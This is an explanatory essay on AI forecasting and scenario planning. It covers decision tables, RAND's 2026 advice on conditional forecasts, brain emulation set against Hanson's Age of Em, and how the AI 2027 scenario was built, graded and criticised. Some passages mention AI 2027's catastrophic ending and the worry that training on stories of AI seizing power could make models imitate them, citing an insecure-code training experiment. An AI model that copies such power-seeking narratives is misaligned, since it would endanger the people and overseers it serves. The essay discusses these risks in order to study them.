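| Policy | AI stalls | AI advances steadily | AI advances fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain people for software jobs | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Set up a flexible fund | 3 | 4 | 5 |

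A detailed story about a stall would favour retraining, while a story about either of the other futures would favour the fund. With all three, the ministry can see that the choice depends mainly on how likely a stall is. When the other two futures are equally likely, retraining is better only if the chance of a stall is above about 52%. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly because it helps people find out which questions they need to forecast.

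Varying a scenario's features together is also important, because examining each one separately can hide how they interact. Convergence Analysis gives the example of how soon AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Someone might generally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, because it leaves more time for safety work. But if safety turns out to be easy, the same person might prefer to have the benefits sooner.

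A single detailed scenario is better than several short ones for working through a long chain of reasoning, such as Hanson's argument from the speed of ems to the size of their cities. A team that spent the same time on ten short scenarios would probably have missed that connection. But a single scenario is a poor way to test a policy that has to work in many different futures.

Sets of scenarios have drawbacks too. Officials may still fixate on one, and Montgomery and Nelson add that having several can make it harder to judge which future is more likely.

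Kokotajlo treats a detailed scenario as a starting point for writing alternatives. He calls the probability of events unfolding exactly as AI 2027 describes "extremely small", and his team gave the scenario two endings so that readers would see it as one possible path. He also encourages people to accept most of the scenario, pick a point where they disagree, and write their own continuation. This saves them from redoing the research, but their versions inherit any errors in the parts they keep. It has also been hard to find people to write scenarios. A contest for new ones attracted about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most of them were very poor.

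### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

Companies and governments often use scenario planning, but there is little evidence for it. In *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi wrote that evidence about its effect on executives' judgement was almost nonexistent. The few existing experiments had reached conflicting conclusions.

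*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments in which experts in the relevant field judged several long-range investments before and after using scenarios. Contrary to earlier researchers' findings, using multiple scenarios made the experts neither more nor less confident overall. An expert's opinion of an investment improved if the investment was useful in the scenario they had worked with, and got worse if it wasn't.

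An expert who had spent a morning studying a scenario in which sea trade booms would probably view building a port more favorably. That could be an improvement, if they had never considered that sea trade might boom, or it could be the bias that Tversky and Kahneman found in readers of detailed stories. Either way, whoever chooses the scenarios has some influence over the decision, and a port company that paid for the exercise would have a reason to include plenty of sea trade.

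These experiments studied people who used scenarios once, so they don't show what happens in an organisation that uses them every year. They also measured judgements about long-range investments but not whether the investments paid off, so they don't show whether scenarios improved those judgements, which is much harder to test than whether scenarios changed them.

Larger studies can be even less conclusive. Researchers surveyed 170 people from ten organisations about their decision-making styles, before and after scenario planning. The study had no comparison group, so any change might have come from spending time with colleagues or from answering the same questions twice. People can also adopt a more careful style without making better decisions.

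In 2024, participants in RAND's war games about AGI recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. This shows that the details of a scenario can affect decisions, which is a good reason to define AGI before starting, but it doesn't show which group chose the better policies.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

RAND's researchers advise governments in a 2026 report to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to plan around a single date. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They prepare because such a war is plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle without preparation.

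This works best for preparations that are useful in many futures, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. If misdirected preparation loses nothing in the earlier example, the net value rises from 0.4 to 2. It is still 0.5 if the broad class has zero probability, because the near variants alone justify the study. Probabilities matter much more when preparation is expensive and useful in only one future. A government choosing between two such preparations has to ask which future is more likely.

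The researchers also recommend deciding in advance what evidence should make planners reconsider. Two of their examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to review plans that assume slow progress.

The report later warns against making such triggers automatic. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years, yet no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what an achievement means when it happens, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. A trigger that only starts a review avoids this problem, but officials can hold the review and then do nothing. They could at least agree beforehand on who has to meet and how soon.

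The evidence to watch for depends on the policy. RAND's researchers think security agencies should respond when a developer demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if nobody can buy the system yet. Employment policy can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs and wages. But governments need years to expand unemployment insurance or retraining, so they would have to build that capacity before job losses begin.

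Large language models wrote most of the report's text. The researchers gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, then checked and revised the drafts many times. They found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that didn't exist. Each co-author checked every reference before publication. The researchers say they saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in a particular direction, but they acknowledge that different models might share blind spots.

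The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but its own first drafts came from products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and the checking seems to have been thorough. The advice also rests on argument and experience in other fields, and the researchers didn't test whether agencies that follow it make better decisions.

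### Putting probabilities on the branches

RAND's researchers think officials underuse forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how policy decisions would affect the outcome. For example, a 20% forecast for some event doesn't show whether a treaty or a new law would change that probability. The researchers therefore recommend *conditional questions*, such as how the expected dates would change under different investment or diplomatic policies.

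Forecasters can also use these questions to turn a story into a probability tree. Suppose they answer three invented questions. Will agents complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own by the end of 2028? If so, will the United States and China agree on binding limits by the end of 2030? In each case, how likely is it that more than 10% of office workers will be unemployed in 2032?

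| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of high unemployment in that branch | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such agents | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Agents, then an agreement | 50% × 20% = 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Agents, but no agreement | 50% × 80% = 40% | 35% | 14% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **18.5%** |

A scenario writer might describe only the branch with agents and no agreement. The table shows that this branch has a 40% chance, and that even then unemployment is more likely than not to stay below 10%. The table also makes the forecast easy to update. If the agents arrive on time, the chance of an agreement is still 20%, so the chance of high unemployment rises to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 35% = 32%.

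Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones. If the agents don't arrive by the end of 2028, nobody can score the forecasts about what would have followed, and forecasting platforms usually cancel such questions. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong and never find out. Asking about nearer events helps, because more of the questions can be scored. RAND's researchers recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would also show whose forecasts deserve more weight.

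A more serious problem is that a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily measure the effect of an action. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous. Governments regulate it with 80% probability if it is, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance of a major accident is:

| | No regulation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | 30% | 20% |
| Safer AI | 3% | 2% |

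Regulation cuts the risk by a third in both rows. But the overall chance of an accident is about 16% if governments regulate and about 8% if they don't, because they mostly regulate when the AI is dangerous. A minister who saw only these overall figures might conclude that regulation causes accidents. To avoid this, forecasters should estimate the risk separately for dangerous and safer AI, and do the same for any other factor that influences both the decision and the outcome.

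### When publishing a scenario changes the future

Reading a scenario may change how people act. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. RAND's researchers quote his later remark that this had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies used the trend as a schedule because each expected to fall behind its rivals otherwise. An AI scenario with dates could also become self-fulfilling, by persuading companies that their rivals will have a certain system by a certain year.

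People often defend scenarios that turn out wrong by saying that many authors publish them to influence readers. Someone who describes a disaster hopes that readers will prevent it. If they do, the forecast will look wrong even though it did what its author wanted. But this defense is also an easy excuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it.

Conditional forecasts make it harder for authors to excuse a wrong prediction by claiming that their warning changed the outcome. For example, an author might give a major accident by 2030 a 30% chance if governments do nothing, and a 10% chance if they require safety tests by 2028. If governments do nothing and no accident happens, the author can't claim credit for preventing one. Readers can also see which action the author expects to reduce the risk.

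Kokotajlo says he is sometimes kept up at night by the worry that AI companies will use AI 2027 to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or to less careful competitors. But he thinks the scenario makes little difference to these companies, because they would find another excuse for what they already wanted to do. He also argues that people need to know where AI is heading if they are to change course. He compares staying silent to noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling nobody, for fear that the driver will accelerate.

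These replies depend on the scenario influencing the public and governments much more than it does companies. That is plausible, because companies already think about AI all the time and most other people don't. But nobody seems to have measured either effect. An investor who had never taken short timelines seriously could be as impressed by the scenario as a politician.

The scenario might also influence AI systems, because developers train language models on text from the internet. A model trained on many stories about AI seizing power might be more likely to imitate them. Kokotajlo replies that developers should remove such stories from the training data, but that nobody should trust a system whose safety depends on what text it was trained on. Similarly, he says, engineers who find raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket should take them out, but the astronauts still shouldn't board.

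This is a good reason not to rely on filtering, but it doesn't show that the stories are harmless. Developers may release a fragile system anyway, and one more story could then slightly raise the risk. The experiment with insecure code by Betley and colleagues shows that training text can matter, but they trained the model on that code alone in a separate round, whereas a single scenario would be a tiny part of a model's training text. Thousands of articles and comments about a famous scenario would have more influence, and whoever wrote the scenario can't remove them.

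## How two detailed scenarios have fared

Hanson's 2016 book is about ems, a type of AI that still doesn't exist, while AI 2027, published in April 2025, is about a type that companies were already selling. By late 2026, there was enough evidence to check some of the assumptions behind both.

### Are ems still likely to come first?

Hanson assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Whether this still looks plausible depends partly on what "halfway" means. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an undated post from the Windows 10 era, he compares brains and computers by income and notes that human brains earn more than half of world income. By that measure, language models are far from halfway. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), while half of world income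 is more than $50 trillion.

AI systems are much further along when measured by ability, as METR's results on long software tasks show. But the assumption is about how far other AI will have come by the time ems arrive, so other AI still has until then to pass the halfway point.

That day still looks distant, because researchers can't yet emulate a fruit fly. In 2024 they completed a map of the brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal each other. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, fires when they reach a threshold, and resets. The map shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. Nobody can measure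 every cell's threshold, so Shiu's team gave all the cells the same one.

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the corresponding cells in living flies, and found that some of the predictions were right and others were wrong.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The company called the result a brain upload. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, and that it hadn't released the link between brain and body, which was the new part of the work.

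HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners then mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fly, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and people were soon posting videos of the fly brain playing video games.

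In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at how these demonstrations worked. Most of those whose code he could find didn't show a complete loop from the senses to movement. One had learned a single song in a rhythm game and made little use of what the fly "saw". In others, people had trained a flexible program on top of the map, so the map contributed little. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The new map could still help, because it includes the nerve cord that connects the brain to the body.

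### How far away is a human em?

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives what he calls optimistic estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He thinks an accurate model of a fly or a young fish could take three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human one could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human brain simulation a few decades away.

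One obstacle is the cost of mapping. Checking a computer's tracing of one rodent neuron costs about $1,000, but to map a human brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be about one cent. AI is quickly making mapping cheaper. Recording what neurons do is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured every individual signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. They also say that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs.

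Hanson's em economy begins with copies of particular people who are already good at their jobs. Even a successful human emulation might not be such a copy. Schons expects the first ones to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't have any one person's memories.

The first emulations might also be unable to learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written with help from the language model Claude, points out that most feasibility studies leave out the changes in synapses behind learning. It predicts that an emulation without these changes would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer. Hanson's short-lived copies need to work for about an hour, and the ems they are copied from need to learn for decades.

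The memo estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the central figure of 20,000 chips comes to $40,000 an hour. To compete with a worker who earns $40 an hour, that cost has to fall a thousandfold, which takes ten halvings. If the cost halves every two and a half years, emulations become competitive after 25 years.

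Most of those chips are needed to store the state of the synapses, not to do calculations. An em at half speed would need almost as much memory, so it would cost almost as much to run. This conflicts with Hanson's assumption that an em's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, which lets an em with small savings retire by slowing down. A very slow em might still be cheap if its owner could move most of its state to cheaper storage.

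### What this does to the scenario's probability

Ems will come first only if they become cheap while other AI still can't replace most workers. Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance of cheap ems by 2060 and a 15% chance that other AI still can't do most jobs by then. The chance of both is 3% if the two are independent. They may not be, because a long stall in chip technology would delay both ems and other AI, while a stall in AI research alone might send money and talent into neuroscience. But to return to the 30% that a reader could have defended in 2016, a reader would now have to be confident that language models will stall for decades.

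Hanson has bet on this more than once, including an early even-odds bet with Joshua Fox in which each side staked the future value of $3,000 invested in shares. Hanson wins if AI derived from brain emulations controls most of the computing power held by machine minds when that power first exceeds that of human brains. He argued that the human mind, like cities, languages and legal codes, contains an enormous amount of detail adapted to its surroundings, and that copying such a system is usually much cheaper than building a substitute from scratch.

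Hanson had a good argument against hand-written AI. But training on human text gives language models a lot of the detail that people have put into words, without anyone copying a brain or writing it all by hand. His argument favoured whichever method could inherit human knowledge most easily, and so far that has been training on text.

Hanson later made a similar bet with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett on whether ems will come before AGI that people build without copying a brain. Barnett posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus under the title *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance. The site also listed his bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and showed a 1% chance that he would win.

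Hanson became more confident in his book. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he says he originally expected the book to inform at least 5% of future situations, half the figure in the passage that Sandberg quotes. He now gives an 80% chance that it will be a useful guide. This conflicts less with the forecasters than it seems to, because the 80% applies to a period after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, and other AI could already be doing most of the work by then. Hanson thinks his scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income. Someone could therefore give ems a 3% chance of coming first and still think the book will be useful if ems arrive later.

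Hanson expects ems to find work because mental tasks and the programs that do them vary enormously, and when two technologies are both this varied, the newer one rarely replaces the older one everywhere. He considers it crazy, though not impossible, to expect one team to find an insight that lets a single system do nearly everything. Language models are a problem for this view even without such an insight, because one network already writes code, translates and answers legal questions. But their uneven abilities support him, since they leave gaps that ems might fill. He still speaks on the subject, and gave a talk under the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in 2026.

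### Which conclusions carry over to language-model agents?

With ems this unlikely to come first, most of the book's value depends on carry-over. Its conclusions don't stand or fall together, because they rest on different assumptions:

| Hanson's conclusion | What it needs | Does it apply to language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers train one worker and copy it | Cheap copying | Yes |
| Short-lived copies do much of the work | Cheap copying | Largely |
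| Wages fall to near the cost of hardware | Cheap copying, and the ability to do practically every job | Not yet |
| Workers run at many speeds, at proportional cost | Variable speed | Over a narrow range |
| Workers retire when their minds become inflexible | Human psychology | No |
| Workers tend to be married and religious | Human psychology | No |
| Minds stay much the same throughout the era | Nobody can redesign them | No |

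AI developers already train one model and then run as many copies as customers will pay for. AI Futures Project adds that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably made by further training the same base model, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If so, the company reused the expensive early training several times, much as Hanson's employers would reuse one well-trained em. But it also means that developers change their models every few months, whereas nobody can usefully redesign Hanson's ems.

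Running more copies of an AI doesn't always get more work done. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. In two weeks they produced about 100,000 lines of code that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. At one stage, though, every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 copies made no more progress than one. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler to give each copy a different part of the problem.

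Hanson suspected that a team of copies might lack variety. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes, which is consistent with his suspicion. Ems would diverge as they gained different experiences, but copies of a language model all start each task from the same state unless someone gives them different instructions or memories.

The project cost just under $20,000, or about $3.70 an hour per agent if all 16 agents ran without a break. That is far below a programmer's wage, but it leaves out Carlini's own time and the cost of developing Claude. The project is also only one case, with an unusually clear test of success, so it is little evidence for Hanson's conclusion about wages.

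Hanson's analysis of speed applies less well to language models. A chip usually handles requests from many users at once. A provider can give faster answers by serving fewer users at a time, but each user then pays for a larger share of the chip. Because a language model produces each word only after the previous one, extra chips barely help beyond some point. Hanson could assume a much wider range of speeds for ems because the neurons in a brain all work at the same time.

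The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached some of Hanson's conclusions without assuming ems. In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, he argues that people pay too much attention to how clever an AI will be and too little to the consequences of its being software. A firm could copy its best engineers with all their unwritten know-how, or copy an entire team that already works well together. Copies of the chief executive could oversee every part of the company. The essay shows that Hanson's reasoning about copying doesn't depend on scanning anyone's brain. It isn't independent evidence that such firms will exist, because Patel also assumes AI that can replace skilled employees.

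### How Kokotajlo's team made AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that language-model agents will become good enough to speed up AI research, and that the resulting better AI will speed it up further. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has one of the best records in competitive forecasting. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

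AI 2027 was written one period at a time, each based on what would follow from the last. When the writers reached an ending, they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. In the first ending they finished, companies keep racing. They then added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

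The central quantity is the *AI R&D progress multiplier*, which measures how much faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than without it. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, which Kokotajlo's team thinks accounts for about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress makes AI progress 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 times as fast overall.

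The team says its forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends, so they are much better grounded than the later ones. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from two and a half months to five years.

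Many readers also took the year in the title as a firmer prediction than it was. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably arrive in a different one. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when each one is unlikely.

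### The 2021 forerunner

Part of the interest in AI 2027 came from an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo's team lists its successes, and *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives some of its errors:

| Forecast from 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer | Correct |
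| Developers get better answers by spending more computing power on each one | Correct |
| Training runs cost $100 million | Correct |
| The United States restricts exports of AI chips in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI-generated propaganda increases | The expected rise didn't materialise |

Three of these six forecasts were right, two were right about the event but wrong about the date, and one was wrong. People who worked on AI 2027 picked these examples from the many claims in the original, so the results can't be treated as a hit rate. The list is still impressive, because few people were paying attention to language models in 2021, and "models will write out their reasoning" is much more specific than "AI will improve".

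Readers also heard of this scenario because it had done well. If fifty people had written such scenarios in 2021, one of them would probably look impressive by luck. Few people wrote scenarios this detailed, which makes luck a less convincing explanation, but it's hard to judge a method from one success. Both incorrect dates in the table were too late, while the errors in AI 2027 have mostly come from predicting things too early.

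### How its authors graded 2025

In February 2026, AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, it estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long as predicted.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so by a simple calculation, it happened at a third of the scenario's pace.

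Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Computing power was mostly on schedule, although the team thought no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

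Overall, the team put the pace at about 65%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team's reason for preferring categories is sensible, since how much computing power companies buy is less uncertain than what AI can do with it. But the result depends on how the predictions are combined, so the difference between 65% and 75% means little.

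In July 2026 the authors revised the figure to about 75%, and their August update gave 70% to 90%. We can see what these figures imply by stretching the calendar. From April 2025, the scenario takes 21 months to reach January 2027, when its rapid year of progress begins, and 33 months to reach the end of that year. Dividing by the pace gives:

| Pace | The rapid year begins | It ends |
|---|---|---|
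| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |

The first row matches the team's own calculation. But the team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved its estimate for a 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This correction is about as large as the difference between the top and bottom rows, so the later dates depend at least as much on the team's model as on what happened in 2025.

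### How much the grading can show

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the authors graded their own scenario. They published the numbers in a spreadsheet and admitted clear misses. For instance, they had written that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the leading American company's lead at two months at most. For most of the qualitative predictions, though, they judged for themselves whether a passage "seems correct", and some predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. One reader pointed out that models are "frequently" updated in the scenario, with no indication of how often. Another, commenting on LessWrong, said that nobody can grade whether a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

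No independent group seems to have graded all of AI 2027 item by item, but its predictions can be compared with those of other forecasters. Participants in a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual result was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. AI 2027 also overestimated the SWE-bench score and slightly underestimated revenue, so some of its errors were common among people who follow AI closely.

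The measure most central to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, is also the least reliable. AI Futures Project graded progress on it as behind schedule, but later explained that its starting estimate had been too high, because METR hadn't yet published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. The team now thinks the speedup in late 2025 was about what it had previously assumed for early 2025. The poor grade therefore comes mostly from the error in the starting estimate, and doesn't show that the speedup has been growing slowly.

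AI 2027 projects that AI will make research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median respondent said AI made their coding twice as fast, but the team thinks this implies a much smaller effect on research as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. The scenario's most famous claims, that AI takes over the research and then surpasses everyone, are about 2027 and later, so events in 2025 could not confirm them.

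Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a reason to be careful about inferring AGI timelines from test scores. Two forecasters can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if only one of them thinks the tests measure what matters, so predicting the scores accurately wouldn't show which of them is right about AGI.

### The critics

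Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 uses storytelling in place of evidence. He thinks the story becomes less plausible with each step. Each new agent is more impressive than the last, but he finds no real explanation of how anyone would build it. Where the technical account lacks detail, the story moves to the president being briefed. He also objects that Kokotajlo's team gave no probabilities for its steps and didn't seriously analyse any alternatives.

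To show how unlikely the dark ending is, he supposes it needs eight breakthroughs or events, each with a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion.

This calculation is much weaker than the rest of his case. The steps clearly aren't independent, because an AI that is excellent at research would make most of the later advances easier. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the total would be about 6%. Marcus also counts a late step as a failed one, because it would delay the whole timeline. That is a fair objection to the dates, but the catastrophe could still happen later, such as in 2032.

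His own predictions have been about as accurate as the scenario's. He doubted that agents would be great at AI research by the end of 2025, and AI Futures Project now accepts that agents were helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of the research. He also expected systems like the scenario's first agent to remain demos for years, but by September 2025 the coding agent Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year.

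The most detailed technical criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer titotal. It concerns the model that Kokotajlo's team used to estimate when AI would be able to do all of a top programmer's work. The model extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one of its main cases, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time *T*, then:

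**time for n doublings = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)**

The total time never exceeds ten times the length of the first doubling, however many doublings are needed. If the first takes five months, AI can complete tasks of unlimited length in just over four years. The starting point makes very little difference. Ten doublings take about 33 months and 20 take about 44, so AI that could only handle tasks a thousandth as long today would reach the same level just 11 months later. Titotal argued that the evidence was far too thin to justify such a curve, and found that a graph the team had shared didn't match the team's own model.

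Lifland acknowledged and corrected some of the errors, but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that someone who can manage a month-long project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but we can't tell from it how much. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a substantially revised model. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

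The faulty graph also affects the grading. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted in a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph that readers saw.

Another critic's predictions should be easier to compare with the scenario. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself. People could easily disagree about what counts as "scary", but this critic would be clearly wrong if AI were doing most of the research at a leading company by then. AI 2027 would be clearly wrong if AI were still only a helpful coding tool.

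### Errors of type and errors of pace

Moving the dates in AI 2027 can correct for a slower pace, but only for quantities that all slow down together, such as test scores and the length of tasks. It doesn't correct the gap between companies. A company that is nine months ahead can devote three months to safety and keep its lead. The real gap is at most about two months, so a company that did this could lose its lead. Parts of the story about which companies can slow down therefore need rewriting, even if the new dates fit well.

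Changing the dates doesn't correct an error about the type of system. If the workers turn out to be language models, Hanson's chapters on marriage and retirement would still need correcting, but his reasoning about training one worker and copying it would need hardly any change. AI 2027 relies on the same reasoning, and one passage could almost be about ems. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of one AI researcher at about 50 times human speed.

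Choosing the right type of system for a scenario was also much easier in 2025 than in 2016, because the leading companies had since settled on language models. Kokotajlo's team therefore deserves little credit for choosing them in AI 2027, though he deserves much more for choosing them in 2021.

Hanson was much less likely to get the pace of events wrong, because most of his claims describe what happens after ems arrive and few have dates. His book therefore couldn't be graded the way AI 2027 was after ten months, but for the same reason we have learned very little in a decade about whether he was right about ems.
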